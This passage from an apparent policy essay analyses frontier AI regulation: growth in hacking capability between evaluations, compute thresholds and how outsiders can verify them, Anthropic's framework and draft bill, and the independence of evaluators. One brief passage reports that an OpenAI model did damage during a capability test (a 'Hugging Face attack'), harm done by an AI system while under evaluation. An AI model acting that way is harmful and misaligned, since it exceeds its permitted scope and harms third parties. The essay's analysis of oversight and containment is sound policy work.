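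AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a possible example. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the next step was too hard or the model was losing its ability to plan over a long attack. If it was losing that ability, its chance of success would fall as the attack went on, because a mistaken idea about the network or a forgotten password can spoil many later steps. Errors can also matter less than the formula implies, since a model can often notice a failed step and retry it until it runs out of tokens.

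### A steady index and a sudden score

Combined indices usually rise more smoothly than scores on particular tasks. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, ARC Prize reported a best score of about 0.5% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the Standard harness. The index would have risen by about seven points in those six months at its usual pace.

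Smooth general progress can produce a sharp rise on a benchmark, because scores change fastest when a model's ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. But the odds of success on ARC-AGI-3 increased about 330-fold. For general progress alone to explain this, each point on the index would have had to multiply the odds by about 2.3, and a benchmark that sensitive would go from 1% to 99% in less than ten months. It seems more likely that the companies also got better at this kind of task in particular.

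Scores on particular tasks would show a jump in one dangerous ability that an index like Epoch's could miss, though perhaps only after the jump had happened. Giving partial credit for steps within those tasks is the best compromise, as long as the testers know which steps matter.

### How much a model can gain between tests

A developer that tests on a schedule also has to allow for growth between one test and the next. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate,

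growth between tests = 2^(months between tests / months per doubling).

A horizon that doubles every four months grows about 2.8-fold (2^(6/4)) in six months, the longest interval Anthropic now allows between scheduled risk reports.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.8x |
| 4.7 months | 1.6x | 2.4x | 5.9x |
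| 4 months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 8x |
| 2 months | 2.8x | 8x | 64x |

The first two rows correspond to AISI's estimates for hacking tasks. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. A developer that relied on the first estimate would have allowed for 1.7-fold growth over six months, while the second implied 2.4-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they were an exception or the start of faster growth, so a margin that covers only average growth is too small.

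The safety margin must also cover the time it takes to run the tests and any ability the tests fail to elicit. Suppose a developer considers a 16-hour hacking horizon dangerous and tests every six months, while the horizon doubles every four months. To allow for growth between tests, it has to act when a test shows a horizon of 5.7 hours. If testing and deciding take another month, that threshold falls to 4.8 hours. If the tests also use a small token budget that understates the horizon sevenfold, as in AISI's comparison of 2 hours with 14, the threshold falls to 41 minutes.

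Acting that early would cause many false alarms. The developer could avoid most of them by using a larger token budget, which would raise the figure back to 4.8 hours, and by testing every three months, which would raise it to 8 hours. Both changes cost money, but they let the developer use a much smaller margin.

### Danger after release and before it

Tests of the leading models can give the rest of society some warning. AISI found that in 2026 the best downloadable models were about four to seven months behind the leading closed models (those with private weights) at hacking, compared with six to ten months in 2025. If that pattern continues, a hospital that hears about a new ability in a closed model has perhaps half a year to fix its software before criminals can use the same ability without restrictions. AISI warns that downloadable models may take longer to match the jump made by Mythos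 Preview.

This warning doesn't help prevent harm that occurs before release. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's AI did the damage during a test of its abilities, so the company couldn't have used the result of that test to decide how well to isolate the AI. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would begin after training, so it wouldn't prevent harm during training. It could prevent harm during the tests only if it restricted them too.

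A developer therefore has to choose its security before it knows what the new model can do. It can start from the abilities of the last model it tested and allow for growth. If that model had an eight-hour hacking horizon six months ago, a four-month doubling time suggests preparing for a horizon of about 23 hours, plus a margin for a sudden jump. A planned training run with ten times the last model's effective compute is a reason to prepare for more than the elapsed time alone suggests.

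A regulator could require the same preparation from any company planning a training run above a compute threshold, including an isolated test environment and protection of the model's weights from the first day of training. The company could then test checkpoints during the run, beginning with tasks that need no network connection, and stop the run if a checkpoint showed more ability than the company's security could contain. A checkpoint could still do harm between tests. Only a ceiling on training could remove that danger, and only for the models it covered.

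## Who can check the threshold and who bears the cost?

A government that demands tighter security before a large training run needs to know that the run is planned and how large it will be. Otherwise, the developer alone decides whether the rule applies. As supporters of compute thresholds say, an outsider can check a count of operations without seeing the model, but this requires the right records, which hardly anyone outside the companies has.

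### Counting someone else's operations

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about three days, 10^26 about a month, and 10^27 about nine and a half months.

Outsiders can often estimate the number of chips, because large data centres are hard to hide, but they rarely know what the chips are doing. A company may use one data centre to train a flagship model, run thousands of small experiments and answer customers' questions. An inspector would need the company's logs of which job ran on which chips, and some way to confirm that the logs were complete.

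Regulators can use cloud companies' records to rule out that a customer crossed the threshold more easily than to prove that it did. On the chips above, 10^26 operations take at least 28 million chip-hours even at top speed, so a customer who rented 5 million can't have reached it on them. A customer who rented 60 million may have trained one model above the threshold or ten below it. A developer could also do the pre-training with one cloud company and the reinforcement learning with another, so that neither sees the total. If a developer uses its own data centres, there are no cloud company records to check.

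Even the approximate training compute of today's leading models is in dispute. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts it at about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish says most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26. Both could be right if other companies use much more compute, but outsiders can't tell because the companies keep their totals secret. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, as ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports.

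A regulator can demand the compute totals in confidence, but the public still can't see them. Disagreement about how much compute leading models take also affects where a threshold should go. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a hundred times below the frontier if leading models take 10^27 FLOP, but only five times below some of them if those take 5 × 10^25.

### Repeating someone else's test

To check a test result, an outsider needs not only records but also the model with its refusals switched off, a large token budget, a good harness, and staff who know enough about hacking or biology to judge what the model did. The outsider also needs tasks the developer hasn't trained on, and must keep them private because published tasks soon end up in training data.

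A tester with an unprotected model is also a target for thieves. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written for governments, would require anyone with such access to protect the model in proportion to the damage a thief could do with it. An accountant with the right logs could verify a compute total, but few organisations have both the specialists and the security to repeat a serious test.

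An evaluator's access depends on the developer unless a law guarantees it. METR reported having only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024, according to Jackson. For its 2026 study of Anthropic, it saw much more, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially valuable and could show other companies how to speed up. The second reason is good, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's work without the details being published.

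A low total of chip-hours is good evidence that a training run stayed below a threshold, so a regulator could use compute records to rule out companies that can't have come near it. Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, so the regulator could save the scarce testers for the remaining companies.

### The fight over a federal line at 10^25

Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and only if those developers have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. They would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator.

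In October, Anthropic's representatives were showing members of Congress a draft bill. A company spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Sacks objected the next day, writing that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November, after Amodei's second essay on pacing, Sacks argued that a threshold of 10^25 would burden small developers and favour companies that could absorb the expense.

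Sacks is right that much of the cost would be fixed. If a year's tests, reports and outside reviews cost $5 million, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but half of revenue for one earning $10 million. The size conditions are meant to spare the smaller company. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes those conditions to the proposed framework, so they would address Sacks's objection only if Congress included them in any law.

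The table applies the framework and California's SB 53 to five invented companies, assuming that all their revenue comes from AI.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | Anthropic's framework | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million | $200 million | Exempt | Exempt |
| Start-up with one huge model | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $40 million | $400 million | Exempt | Basic duties |
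| Growing company | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $600 million | $300 million | Covered | Exempt |
| Laboratory with no product | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | None | $1.2 billion | Covered | Exempt |
| Large company with efficient models | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | $2 billion | $900 million | Exempt | Exempt |

The framework covers neither start-up, so Sacks's objection fails for the companies he seems most worried about. The second might have fewer duties than it does now. Baker Botts says the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting. If those laws include SB 53's basic duties, no equivalent federal rule would replace them for this company.

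His "eventually" could be soon, since a company with $50 million in AI revenue that triples every year passes $500 million in about 25 months. It is hardly small by then, but it takes on all the duties at once. It is also unclear who counts as a model's developer. If a software company that fine-tunes a downloadable model must count the 4 × 10^25 FLOP someone else used to train it, many companies with $500 million in AI revenue could be covered. A rule like the European Commission's, which counts a company as the developer only if its extra training uses more than a third of the original compute, would exclude most of them.

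Legislators could also lower the size conditions. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave annual revenue of around $100 million as one possible cut-off, a fifth of the figure the company now proposes. Exempt companies may bear some costs even if these conditions stay the same. Baker Botts expects safety testing and incident reporting to shape contracts between AI suppliers and the businesses that use their models.

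The size conditions mostly determine which companies are covered. At the falling chip prices described earlier, renting the chips for a 10^25 run would cost about $3.5 million in 2026. That is less than half a percent of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore matters mainly for large companies that train efficiently, which is how Anthropic describes itself.

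McCandlish said that the lower line might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Suppose Anthropic releases ten models in a year, eight of them between 10^25 and 10^26, while a rival releases ten that are all above 10^26. Lowering the line covers eight more of Anthropic's models and none of the rival's. Both companies then have ten covered models, so Anthropic's burden grows more but ends up no heavier than its rival's. McCandlish conceded that he can't see other developers' training data. His claim is plausible, but it relies on Anthropic's belief that it trains more efficiently than they do.

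In September, Sacks had suggested that the company's preferred rules might be a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). A law with the size conditions would be a poor way to suppress challengers, since it would not apply to them until they were large. The charge would be stronger if Congress kept the 10^25 threshold and dropped the conditions.

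Testing can also delay releases. Sacks has warned of "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", as quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The columnist replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them. This shows that competition can survive regulation, but a restaurant inspection is much quicker than a thorough test of an AI model.

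Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If companies submit 15 models a year and an agency can test only 12, six will be waiting after two years, and the newest will wait six months. The June framework largely avoids this backlog because it doesn't make every release wait for approval. A law that required government testing before release, as Amodei proposed in November, would need either an agency with enough staff or several approved testers.

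### Thresholds on the developer

If conditions on company size mostly determine which developers a law covers, the law could drop its compute threshold and regulate companies directly. Dean Ball, who had criticised compute thresholds in 2024, proposed this with Ketan Ramakrishnan in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They suggested a trigger based on a company's yearly spending on AI research, with $1 billion as an example. They argue that many risks come from how a company behaves, including how it guards its model weights and uses its models internally, rather than from the properties of any single model.

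A spending threshold has an advantage for models like GPT-5, which probably took less compute than its predecessor but was more capable. A company can't escape it by training a smaller model or by spreading its research over thousands of experiments. Better methods also don't weaken it the way they weaken a compute threshold, because leading companies tend to spend their savings on further research.

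Legislators already use parts of this idea. California puts heavier duties on companies with more revenue, but only if they first cross the compute line. The licensing scheme in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, applies in full only above very high revenue and AI-spending thresholds, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*.

Revenue is also easier to check than training compute, at least for companies with audited accounts. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026)), so it now has to publish its accounts. But accountants don't have a standard definition of "AI revenue". If a search engine uses AI to choose which advertisements to show, the company could argue for counting all its advertising income or almost none. California avoids this problem by counting the gross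 revenue of a developer and its affiliates, which also prevents a large company from escaping the threshold by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary.

A revenue test can take effect too late, however. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grows from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until 2028. A laboratory can also build a dangerous model before it sells anything. A spending test covers the laboratory in the table that has no product, but not a group that copies an existing ability cheaply. As methods improve, matching a model that once cost tens of millions of dollars to train may cost only a few million, and no plausible revenue or spending threshold would cover everyone who can afford that.

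In a 2026 paper on auditing AI companies, Miles Brundage and colleagues instead define the frontier by time, as systems no more than 12 months behind the best. This definition covers a small developer that catches up and drops a large one that falls behind. It would also cover developers of the best downloadable models if, as AISI found, those models are only four to seven months behind at hacking.

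But someone has to measure the gap, which brings back the problems of testing. How much capability a twelve-month gap represents also depends on the pace of progress. If time horizons double every seven months, a model a year behind has about 30% of the leader's horizon. If they double every four months, it has an eighth. And a model that was dangerous when it led the field drops out of the definition a year later, though it may be no safer.

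Company thresholds thus suit duties such as security, incident reporting and oversight of internal research, but they are a poor way to track a dangerous capability as it spreads. To do that, a regulator needs the power to examine individual models, whoever made them, such as the European Commission's power to designate models below its compute threshold.

### Who may move a line

Any of these numbers will need changing, and governments differ on who can change them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General update the bill's definitions by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, beginning in 2027, so only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold. In the EU, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a rule made under powers the AI Act gives it,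 but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change.

California's method gives companies more certainty and keeps the decision with elected legislators, but it is slow. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that autumn, the change takes effect in January 2028. By then, developers would need only a third to a sixth as much compute for the same capability as in January 2027, based on the threefold to sixfold yearly efficiency gains estimated earlier.

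A company needs to know the rules before it spends tens of millions of dollars on a run. An agency could give notice by applying a new threshold only to runs that begin at least six months after it announces the change. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. If it improves sixfold a year, the factor is about 2.4. Both are much smaller than the tenfold buffer that Heim and Koessler suggested. The agency could therefore give companies fair notice with little loss of accuracy, whereas a new law could take years if legislators disagree.

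Anthropic's framework is closer to the European method. A government agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and courts and procedural rules would limit its discretion. Anthropic also says that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

A regulator's discretion worries both people who fear it will do too much and people who fear it will do too little. Thezvi reports that one early reader of the FRONTIER Act, who had asked an AI model about it, objected because the regulator could move the thresholds. Critics with this concern fear the agency might extend the rules to developers of open models. Thezvi worries that the official in charge might not want to enforce the law at all, while the act would permanently prevent the states from stepping in. An agency that can lower a threshold can usually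 raise it too. A legislature could limit both dangers by letting the agency move a threshold only within a set range, such as a factor of ten either way, and requiring it to publish the evidence.

### Who pays the evaluator

Most of these proposals rely on outside evaluators, whom developers often choose and pay. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and would have to report an imminent risk to it within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

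A flat fee removes the most direct incentive for leniency, but an evaluator who reports unfavorable results may still lose next year's contract. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. thezvi adds in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the developer's chosen evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A lenient evaluator would then mislead the regulator as well as the public.

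Letting companies choose their evaluator makes this worse even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, independently of the others. A company that can consult all five and use the most favourable report has a 67% chance of getting the model cleared (1 − 0.8^5). If the government assigns one evaluator at random, the chance is 20%.

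Anthropic's framework calls this risk "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund. The draft bill was less definite, and Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company was still considering how to prevent such shopping.

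California's expert panel recommended in November that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of any that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning the evaluations itself. It also recommended a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would tax audits, which the state wants more of, but the effect should be small if audits are compulsory and companies can't save money by choosing fewer.

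Pooled money and random assignment don't remove personal ties. Sacks has said that METR isn't independent because it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Such ties are likely in a small field where the people able to test advanced models have often worked together. They are a reason to disclose conflicts of interest and to require a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have assessed, both of which Anthropic's framework suggests. But they aren't enough reason to dismiss METR's findings, which included the unwelcome news that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

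The expense of an audit is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large developer. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill, which requires audits, as a sign that they don't expect it to be onerous. Their support is little evidence of what an audit would cost a smaller company, which is another reason to keep the size conditions.

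Qualified evaluators are in shorter supply than money. Anthropic concedes in its framework that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist, but the framework would require developers to start using one within six months of a law's enactment. California has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December to complete the main work on its register of auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. If a federal law came first, developers might have to choose from a handful of evaluators before anyone had agreed on what qualifies them.
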